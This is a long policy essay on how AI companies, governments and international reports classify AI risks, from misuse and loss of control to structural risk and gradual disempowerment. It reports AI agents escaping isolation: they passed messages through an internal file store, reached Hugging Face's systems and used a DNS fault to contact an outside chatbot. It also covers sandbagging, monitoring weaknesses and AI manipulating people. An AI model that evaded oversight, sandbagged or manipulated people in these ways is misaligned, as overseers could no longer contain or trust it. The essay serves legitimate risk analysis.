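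OpenAI hesitated to set thresholds for loss of control partly because it wanted thresholds only for risks it could measure. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests, can make the results unreliable. Tests for misuse are easier to trust if the model simply does what its user wants, because such a model would not sandbag when asked to help with a virus.

As a result, misuse came first in practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) stated that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly because of "high-stakes human misuse". Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, had found accidents easier to fund than misuse in 2016, because researchers had concrete technical problems to offer. At Anthropic nine years later, misuse was the category with concrete tests. The priorities were opposite under the same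 two categories, so the categories alone can't have determined them.

### A threshold that fits neither group

Companies worry about the automation of AI research because it could bring every other danger sooner, even though it isn't harmful in itself. Anthropic considers a model to have reached its threshold for this risk if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

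Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress by results. Suppose developers normally triple the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Having twice as many researchers, or researchers who each work twice as fast, wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

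Anthropic gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one reason for this threshold, which is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a structural risk. But the safeguards it recommends are all against misuse or misalignment. It says a developer should show that outsiders can't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that its own staff can't either, "up to and including the company's CEO", and that the model doesn't have dangerous goals. The limits on staff address the gap in DeepMind's definitions, since they might stop an executive who wanted to seize power. None of these safeguards would help if one country gained a decisive military advantage by using the model as its developer intended.

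This is better evidence of the split's influence than DeepMind's plan, which defined its areas by the available remedies from the start. Anthropic's staff noticed a danger outside the two categories and thought it serious enough for a threshold, yet the remedies they wrote down all came from within the categories. They may have had no better remedy to suggest, since a company has few ways to protect the balance of power apart from not building the model.

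### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion, the risk of a model changing people's beliefs on a large scale. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed it. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

The same announcement listed five criteria for a tracked risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say there which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The last is a likely candidate, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it, although its effect on an election can be impossible to undo. That criterion would also exclude many gradual structural harms, unless OpenAI judged them irreversible in advance.

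Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" that September. It was meant for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

One company stopped tracking a harm, and the other started tracking much the same one. They seem to have disagreed about how severe or sudden it might be. The split doesn't explain the difference, because both companies had the same two main categories and the harm belongs to misuse in either framework.

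### Competition as an exception to the rules

Competition now affects what the three companies' thresholds require, though none of the companies has a threshold for competition itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy promised that the company would pause, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

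Anthropic changed this in February 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, finds that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

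Anthropic promises more caution when it is ahead. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to show that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model behaves in much the same way.

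So the frameworks did include a structural problem, but as a reason for companies to make fewer unconditional promises. DeepMind's plan also warns of a "race to the bottom on safety" and leaves preventing it to governance.

### METR's review of the case against misalignment

Anthropic's policy now requires a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on misalignment and automated research. It argues in part that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder kinds. The misalignment section also considers people who deliberately engineer a misaligned model. That is misuse by the usual definition, but a monitor would face much the same task whoever had put the bad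 goal there.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk in July had probably been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

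Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but removed nothing. METR changed some wording and part of its methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but it didn't change its conclusions.

METR had accepted what DeepMind's plan calls an argument from inability, the kind that companies already used for misuse. Anthropic's policy allows the early case against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" but requires other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic may soon need that evidence. In November, METR again found in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the same July models had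 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Once models are capable enough, a company has to show that it can trust or contain them, and METR found that part of the evidence weak.

The categories can also divide the work of checking a company. METR reviewed the two sections separately and had much better access to Anthropic's data for the second. Anthropic's policy allows it to give different sections to different outside experts. This is sensible, because a virologist can't judge an argument about hidden goals, but it may leave nobody responsible for a danger that falls between two sections.

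### OpenAI's pauses and its November account

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 began with a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that it could see everything they could do. Companies run such tests largely to find out what a criminal could do with a model, but no criminal was involved in this escape.

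日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese newspaper report, gives the details from OpenAI's own investigation. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents that should have been isolated from one another wrote files to an internal store of software components and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

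OpenAI's 2025 framework was poorly designed for handling misalignment. Models at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and only those at the higher "Critical" level also needed them during development. Waiting until release makes sense for misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, but a misaligned model can do damage while still in the laboratory. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, cyberattacks were the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what to do about Critical models.

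In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. It admitted that its monitoring, which concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, had not covered every run in which models used tools. Better coverage added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

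OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Its age is a simpler explanation for its faults than the two-way split, though both explanations could be true. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require such a pause. METR's review two months later gives some reason to doubt this, since it credited the models' limited abilities more than the guardrails.

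In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described protections against both criminal users and the model's own misbehaviour. Later that month an agent in training found another way out. According to 日本時事新聞, it used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

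OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that are difficult to predict.

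OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises its safeguards by the stage a model has reached:

- **Research.** OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and its strongest models keep trying to break the isolation.
- **Use by staff.** The model can now reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI therefore tests its alignment first and depends more on that, along with continued monitoring.
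- **Public release.** Users who want to cause harm become a danger too. OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models, and looks for misuse across many accounts after release.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A central control system can stop research models' output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no stop button.

OpenAI's plan still covers both misuse and misalignment, and both appear in its heading for public release. But its stages deal with misalignment first, the reverse of the order in which the earlier frameworks took effect. OpenAI made this change after two escapes, much as nuclear operators gave more attention to security after September 11.

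### What a company can change

The usual defence of the companies' scope is that a plan should cover what the company itself can do. DeepMind's researchers can change how they train a model, but they can't write a treaty. A safety framework that mostly listed other people's duties wouldn't give employees much guidance, and companies can call for action by others elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, used its October policy paper to ask governments for measures that "shift incentives" as well as joint action by developers, and its leaders later proposed shared limits on capability.

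The objection is that companies help create the competition they leave out of their frameworks. In Mowshowitz's post, Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team to design its own chips, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the end of its unconditional promise to pause. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before the industry's call to slow down, and that the policy needed to be more flexible. He listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting a California AI law, delaying the release of its Mythos model and filtering biological requests very strictly.

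Amodei's list is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic only follows its commercial interests. It also weakens the case for leaving competition out, because a company that can help pass a law and hold back a product has some influence over the conditions in which everyone competes. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can slow down alone for at least a couple of weeks, but not that it could do so for a year, over which Anthropic's worry about being overtaken is much more plausible.

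DeepMind's researchers leave structural risks out of their plan on the grounds that a developer can do little about them. Their definition of structural risk makes this omission look more inevitable than it is, because it considers changes to one person or one system but not to one company. There are only a few leading developers, so if one of them built more slowly, it could noticeably reduce the pressure on the rest, just as one nuclear state could ease a stand-off with its only rival. A risk that one company could reduce in this way would still count as structural, so the plan would leave it out.

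A company could instead set rules for its own part in the race, and Anthropic's policy does this to a limited extent. If Anthropic concludes that AI developers are together creating a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it has to explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and an independent trust also have to approve the report. These requirements apply only after Anthropic has decided that the risk is high, and they don't cover the earlier decisions about chips, computing power and automated research that help set the pace for everyone else.

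## How governments and international reports sorted the risks

AI companies leave structural risks out of their plans partly because they expect governments to deal with them. Governments can pass laws, fund research that companies won't, and negotiate with one another. But when they first met to discuss the most advanced AI, in November 2023, they also focused on misuse and loss of control.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

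The British government hosted the meeting at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models might do catastrophic harm. They thought this harm could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

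The signatories covered human rights, fairness, bias and privacy in a separate paragraph. They called these issues "critically important" too, but the joint work they promised was about the most capable models. They also left each country free to classify risks in its own way.

Before the summit, British officials chose misuse and loss of control as its focus, as they wrote in *AI Safety Summit introduction* (UK Government). They didn't want to minimise wider societal risks, and pointed to existing work on other harms at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. Officials knew about societal harms when they decided not to make them a focus, since the government's own discussion paper for the summit covered them as well as misuse and loss of control, according to IET, the British engineering institution.

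The scope statement came before the meeting and shaped what ministers discussed there, which is fairly good evidence that the two-way split directed work. The split didn't exclude everything else, though. A government statement to UK Parliament reported substantial discussion of disinformation and inequality, and it listed possible leaps in capability beside misuse and loss of control as "particularly pressing". Such leaps fit neither category, and neither does the automated AI research in company frameworks.

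The officials' reason for the narrow focus makes sense for bias and privacy, which other international bodies were already discussing. It is weaker for a nuclear crisis that AI makes worse. For instance, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, then under negotiation, exempts national defence.

### Britain's institute and its new name

At the summit, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models but doesn't regulate the companies that make them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Government, 2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" that had taken people by surprise.

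The institute's plans were broader than the summit's agenda. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it would evaluate misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would also explore bias and misinformation.

In early 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts. The institute had 23 technical researchers by then and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Summerfield and colleagues later published "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), which tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended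 to make its claims less accurate.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are forms of misuse. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

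People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to All Global News' *UK AI Body Renamed, Focuses on Security*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quoted the government as saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although bias had been among its subjects at launch.

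UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports the disappointment of Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He thought the government was turning from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the new partnership with a defence laboratory. It warns that advanced AI has security weaknesses, so using it in defence could endanger the country. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), by contrast, describes the change as a broader mandate that covers both safety and security, but it gives the wrong month for the renaming and is probably not the most reliable source.

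The institute's new name doesn't fit its later work very well, because "security" in the nuclear industry concerns intentional acts and the institute continued to research loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million for work on alignment and control, with partners including Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic. The renaming did shift emphasis from bias to crime.

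### The change in the United States

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute about the same time as Britain. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the two would work "in lockstep", according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

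The Commerce Department wanted the centre to test for demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also wanted the centre to check foreign AI systems for hidden back doors and assess how the United States was doing in international AI competition. The department thus treated competition as something to track rather than as a source of danger.

The department's examples didn't include loss of control. On paper, this was a sharper change than the British one, which left room for alignment research under the heading of security. Both governments gave misuse more prominence. The split between misuse and loss of control can't explain this shift, because it had been available throughout. The governments' concerns about national security and economic growth are a better explanation.

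### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a regular scientific report on advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), 75 experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- **Malicious use.** People use AI to harm others, for example through scams, cyberattacks or biological weapons.
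- **Malfunctions.** AI causes harm that its users didn't intend. This group includes biased decisions and bad medical advice as well as loss of control.
- **Systemic risks.** Harm comes from the widespread development and use of AI, such as job losses or growing energy use.

The first two groups are the familiar split between misuse and accidents. The third resembles Karnofsky's "other risks" of 2016, with more examples, and differs from structural risk. For instance, the experts counted copyright infringement as systemic. But a single company can stop infringing by licensing what it uses, so much of that harm wouldn't be structural by the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed.

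Bengio and the other experts treated competition between developers as a "cross-cutting risk factor", a condition that makes several risks more likely or more severe, rather than placing it in one of the three groups. They explained that a leading model is expensive to build but cheap to supply to each extra customer, so the company that releases the best one may quickly win much of the market. This gives every developer a reason to hurry. Countries may also compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules.

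The other societal risk factors were slow regulation, uncertainty about who is legally responsible for harm, and the difficulty of tracking how people use AI. The technical ones included developers' poor understanding of their own models and the growing independence of AI agents.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and kept the three groups. It discussed competition as one of the things that make risks hard to manage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put competition under "market failures" in the chapter on managing risk. The table shows where each edition placed some of the main subjects.

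| Subject | 2024 interim edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Bias | Malfunction | Malfunction | Left out |
| Job losses | Systemic | Systemic | Systemic |
| Threats to human autonomy | No heading | No heading | Systemic |
| Privacy, copyright, the environment | Systemic | Systemic | Left out |
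| Reliance on a few models | Systemic | Systemic | Obstacle to managing risk |
| Competition between developers | Risk factor | Obstacle to managing risk | Obstacle to managing risk |

Treating competition only as a risk factor leaves out Critch's "production web", which the developers' own lists of risks also omitted. The experts were inconsistent about what counted as a risk and what counted as a risk factor. If hospitals and banks all rely on one model, a single fault can disrupt all of them at once. This shared reliance makes a malfunction worse, so by the interim edition's definition it should have been a risk factor, but the experts listed it as a systemic risk until 2026.

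### A narrower edition in 2026

Bengio, Clare and their co-authors reduced the systemic risks from six to two: job losses, which had been on the earlier lists, and risks to human autonomy, which had not. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Human autonomy is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Relying on AI tools may weaken critical thinking, and people often trust a system's answers without checking them. Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, and a small share of these users show signs of greater loneliness.

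The contents pages give a rough measure of the change in emphasis. Systemic risks filled about 9 of the 22 pages on the three groups in 2024 (41%), and 12 of 51 in 2026 (24%). Malicious use rose from 27% to 51% of the pages. India's technology minister wrote in a foreword that the new edition reviewed the concentration of power, but it has no section devoted to that subject.

Bengio and colleagues concentrated on "emerging risks", which come from AI at the limits of its current abilities, citing the Bletchley Declaration for this focus. They wanted to leave broader social questions to other efforts, such as the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. They also thought their analysis would be most useful where evidence was scarce. In those areas, policymakers may act too early and choose measures that don't work, or wait for proof and leave people unprotected.

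The decision to focus on emerging risks explains which subjects were dropped better than the two-way split does. The split doesn't explain why bias was dropped, since it counted as a malfunction and so fit one of the two older categories, or why job losses were kept, since they fit neither. Still, people could reasonably disagree about whether AI's energy use is less of an emerging problem than its effect on jobs.

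The new edition defined loss of control more narrowly than companies and journalists often do, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". By this definition, the escape of OpenAI's agent in September 2026 was a malfunction and perhaps a warning of something worse, but not a loss of control, because staff stopped it.

Systemic risks also had fewer remedies. The interim edition covered only technical ways to reduce risk, although Bengio's group called political and legal measures "equally important". The edition had sections on technical methods for fairness and privacy, but none for job losses. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) welcomed the 2025 edition's account of why AI risks are hard to manage, but criticised the mainly technical approach to safety.

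The 2026 edition added a section on societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. For job losses, the suggestions included unemployment insurance, retraining and monitoring which occupations are at risk. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. They also warned that "defence-in-depth", using several safeguards in case one fails, may be less effective against systemic risks than against misuse and malfunctions.

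### What the European Union means by "systemic"

European law uses "systemic risk" for something quite different. In the EU's AI Act it refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the cause. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models always have to assess:

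| Systemic risk in the EU code | Place in the two-way split |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Usually misuse, though a model could also do it unprompted |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |

All four risks on the EU's list fit the split between misuse and loss of control, without the International AI Safety Report's third group, systemic risks. The list leaves out job losses, which that report has classed as systemic in every edition. Readers who see that a company has assessed its model's "systemic risks" under the EU code might therefore assume that it studied the effect on employment, though it had no specific duty to do so.

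The first draft of the code, in November 2024, had also named large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, but neither was on the final list of four. Companies still have to look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, but they have more discretion over which of these to take further.

The list matters more than a chapter heading because companies that sign the code have to act on it. Before they release a model, they must analyse each listed risk and decide whether it is acceptable. They also promise to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Much of the required testing was already covered by the leading companies' own frameworks, so the code may have changed their work less than the list suggests. The code does give them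 a reason to continue that testing if they lose interest, but it offers no comparable protection to research on discrimination or competition.

### Singapore's stages of defence

The Singapore Consensus sorts research by the stage at which a safeguard works, rather than by intent. It began in April 2025, when scientists from several countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. They grouped these into three stages: assessing a system's risks, developing it safely, and controlling it once it is running. After a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth stage.

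A model that is good at hacking shows how the stages work:

1. **Risk assessment.** Researchers test what the model can do and how much it would help an attacker.
2. **Development.** The developer tries to build a safer model, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data.
3. **Control.** Monitors watch the model while it runs and block harmful actions.
4. **Societal resilience.** Other people prepare for an attack that gets through. They repair weak software faster, share reports of incidents and keep essential services going.

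Many of these measures help whether a criminal directs the attack or the model starts it without being asked, so a researcher who builds a better monitor doesn't have to choose between the two. By contrast, the preference Open Philanthropy stated in 2025 made jailbreak research more attractive if the bad behaviour was accidental.

In Singapore, Bengio and colleagues made resilience a separate stage because prevention had not been enough. Reports of AI misuse had risen steeply, especially reports of cyberattacks and fake sexual images. New models had increased the number of weaknesses found in some important software by more than 1,000%. Users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download, and these models were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Filtering the training data makes dangerous abilities much harder to restore, but methods that try to delete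 dangerous knowledge later have so far resisted only a few hundred steps of retraining.

This scheme clearly includes multi-agent safety, which DeepMind's plan had mostly set aside as structural. The participants wanted developers to design agents that can cooperate without colluding, and testers to examine groups of agents as well as single ones. They gave the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. Under resilience, they called for ways to identify agents and trace what they do online. The arrangement by stages probably made these subjects easier to include, as did the release of far more agents by companies in the previous year.

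Competition is again mostly outside the scope, because the participants excluded research on policy. They did look for safety research that rivals could share without losing an advantage, and compared it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. They also recommended work on computer chips that could prove what kind of program is running without revealing the program. Such chips might help companies check that rivals were keeping to limits like those OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026.

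For policymakers, the participants regrouped their priorities into seven subjects. Three concern misuse: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and child safety and image-based abuse. A fourth, the safety of downloadable models, is also largely about misuse, and a fifth is loss of control. So the older categories returned when researchers had to explain their work to governments. The other two subjects, mental health and AI agents in the economy, don't fit the split as neatly. For example, a chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person's delusions without escaping anyone's control and without anyone intending harm.

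### Staff, tests and grants for the third group

The British institute is the best evidence that a heading for societal risks can lead to work on them. It had such a heading from the beginning, hired a research director for it within months, and paid for large experiments. The International AI Safety Report can't have caused this, because its interim edition came out later.

In May 2024, the same month as the interim edition, the British government also announced a grant programme for "systemic AI safety". The overlap with the report's vocabulary is unsurprising, since the institute also hosted the report's secretariat. According to Bengio and colleagues, the institute has since awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, worth up to £4 million in all. The Alignment Project started with almost four times as much, though some of its money came from partners. The institute's spending on misuse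 is harder to compare, because much of it presumably goes on staff and testing rather than grants.

Some of the £4 million was for harms within the two-way split. When the government opened the programme to applicants in October 2024, its examples included deepfakes and cyberattacks, which are normally classed as misuse. "Systemic" referred both to the cause of the harm and to what the research would protect, such as banks or public services. Similarly, the institute ran its experiments on political persuasion as research on societal impacts, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report discusses persuasion mainly under malicious use.

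Laboratories test models before release much less for their effect on jobs than for their usefulness in making weapons. They can measure in a few weeks whether a model helps people make a weapon, but its effect on unemployment will depend on how thousands of employers use it over several years. Studying that effect requires economists and labour market data. Some money is available for this research, including $10 million that Anthropic has promised for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

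The treatment of bias is a reason not to attach too much importance to headings. Both the British institute and the International AI Safety Report dropped it, even though researchers had better evidence of harm from bias than from most of the other risks and had technical methods to reduce it.

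## Gradual disempowerment as a challenge to both categories

Most lists of AI risks since 2015 have included job losses, usually as a social problem well short of catastrophe, but some researchers now argue that they could be the start of a catastrophe. As AI replaces people in companies, governments and culture, people might slowly lose their influence over all three, even if nobody misuses AI and no AI system seizes power. These researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Karnofsky gave gradual harms less priority in 2016 partly because people would have time to respond, but on this argument people would lose the means to respond as their influence declined.

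### Christiano's slow failure

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, described an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like*. He thought that AI catastrophe would probably not look like a powerful machine taking its creators by surprise. In the first part of the essay, he distinguished goals that people can measure quickly from goals they can't. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep whichever work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether you have succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected it to help far more with goals that people can measure quickly.

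At first this would look like progress. A police force with better AI would bring down reported crime and make people feel safer. Eventually the easiest way to improve those figures would be to suppress complaints and hide the force's failures. Companies would move from making useful products to manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Some investors would want to do some good with their profits, and their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had.

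For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to find the faults, and that AI would also be optimizing for something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano expected honest disagreement about whether things were going badly, since people really would be getting richer. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper", much like the "whimpers" on Bostrom's 2002 list.

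The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano presented both parts as possible results of failing at "intent alignment", or getting AI to try to do what its users want. The slow catastrophe in the first part was therefore a form of misalignment, and the 2020 survey of researchers counted it as one. The essay left open whether people could lose control just as slowly to AI that did what its users asked.

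### The six-step argument of 2025

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argued that people could gradually lose power to AI systems. The paper came partly from the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group. The co-authors included David Krueger, who had criticized the two-way split two years earlier, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto.

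Kulveit's group wrote that discussion of AI risk mostly concerned two scenarios, deliberate misuse and a misaligned system that abruptly takes power, and that these had motivated most work on existential risk. This description fits the company frameworks and the counts of research papers fairly well. It is harder to show that the focus on these scenarios led researchers to neglect gradual disempowerment. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mentioned that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape. He called this possibility and others "worthy of reflection" but chose to write about takeover. A single paper has to limit its subject, and Bales didn't give either category as his reason for the choice.

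The main argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and shopping, and partly because all three need human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the outcomes may drift away from what they want.
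4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, money buys political influence, which can be used to make more money.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit's group distinguished explicit control, which people exercise on purpose, from implicit control, which they have because institutions can't run without them. A company needs employees, who may resign or go to a newspaper if it does something terrible. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. People seldom notice implicit control because they have never lived without it. Explicit control may also depend on implicit control, since rulers have more reason to respect an election when they need the voters' cooperation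 afterwards.

None of the six steps requires a malicious person or an AI system that disobeys instructions, so the danger is neither misuse nor loss of control in the sense of one system escaping its developers. It resembles Critch's "production web", but it also extends to governments and culture, which people might otherwise use to restrain the companies.

### How people could lose control of the economy

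Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People therefore influence the economy both by choosing what work to do and by choosing what to buy. A company usually fails if nobody wants its products or nobody will work for it.

A hypothetical economy that produces $100 a year shows how both kinds of influence could shrink. Workers earn $60, owners of capital receive $40, and households spend $70. Suppose AI then does most jobs more cheaply, so wages fall to $15 and the other $45 goes to the owners of the AI and the machines it runs on. If more computers and power stations offer the best returns, the owners will invest much of that money in them. Household spending might fall to 30% of output, and most companies would then produce for other companies or the state.

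People could still be better off. If total output tripled to $300, households would spend $90 instead of $70, even though their share had fallen by more than half. Kulveit's group called this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have much less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get what they need, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (ICML 2025), a later version of the group's argument, warned that this could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources.

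The example assumes that AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive, and that owners invest their gains instead of spending them. Neither has happened on this scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, so the third step is still a forecast.

Even a large fall in people's share of the economy needn't be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI isn't enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. In the invented economy, voters who still controlled the government could tax the owners and share out the money, so the argument holds only if the state fails to do this.

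### States and culture

Kulveit's group expected the state to change for much the same reasons that Longview later gave: a government that gets its revenue from AI and has automated its police and offices no longer depends on its citizens. Strikes would also lose their force if nobody needed the strikers' labor. AI could run public services better than people do, so the officials approving each handover to AI might see it as an improvement.

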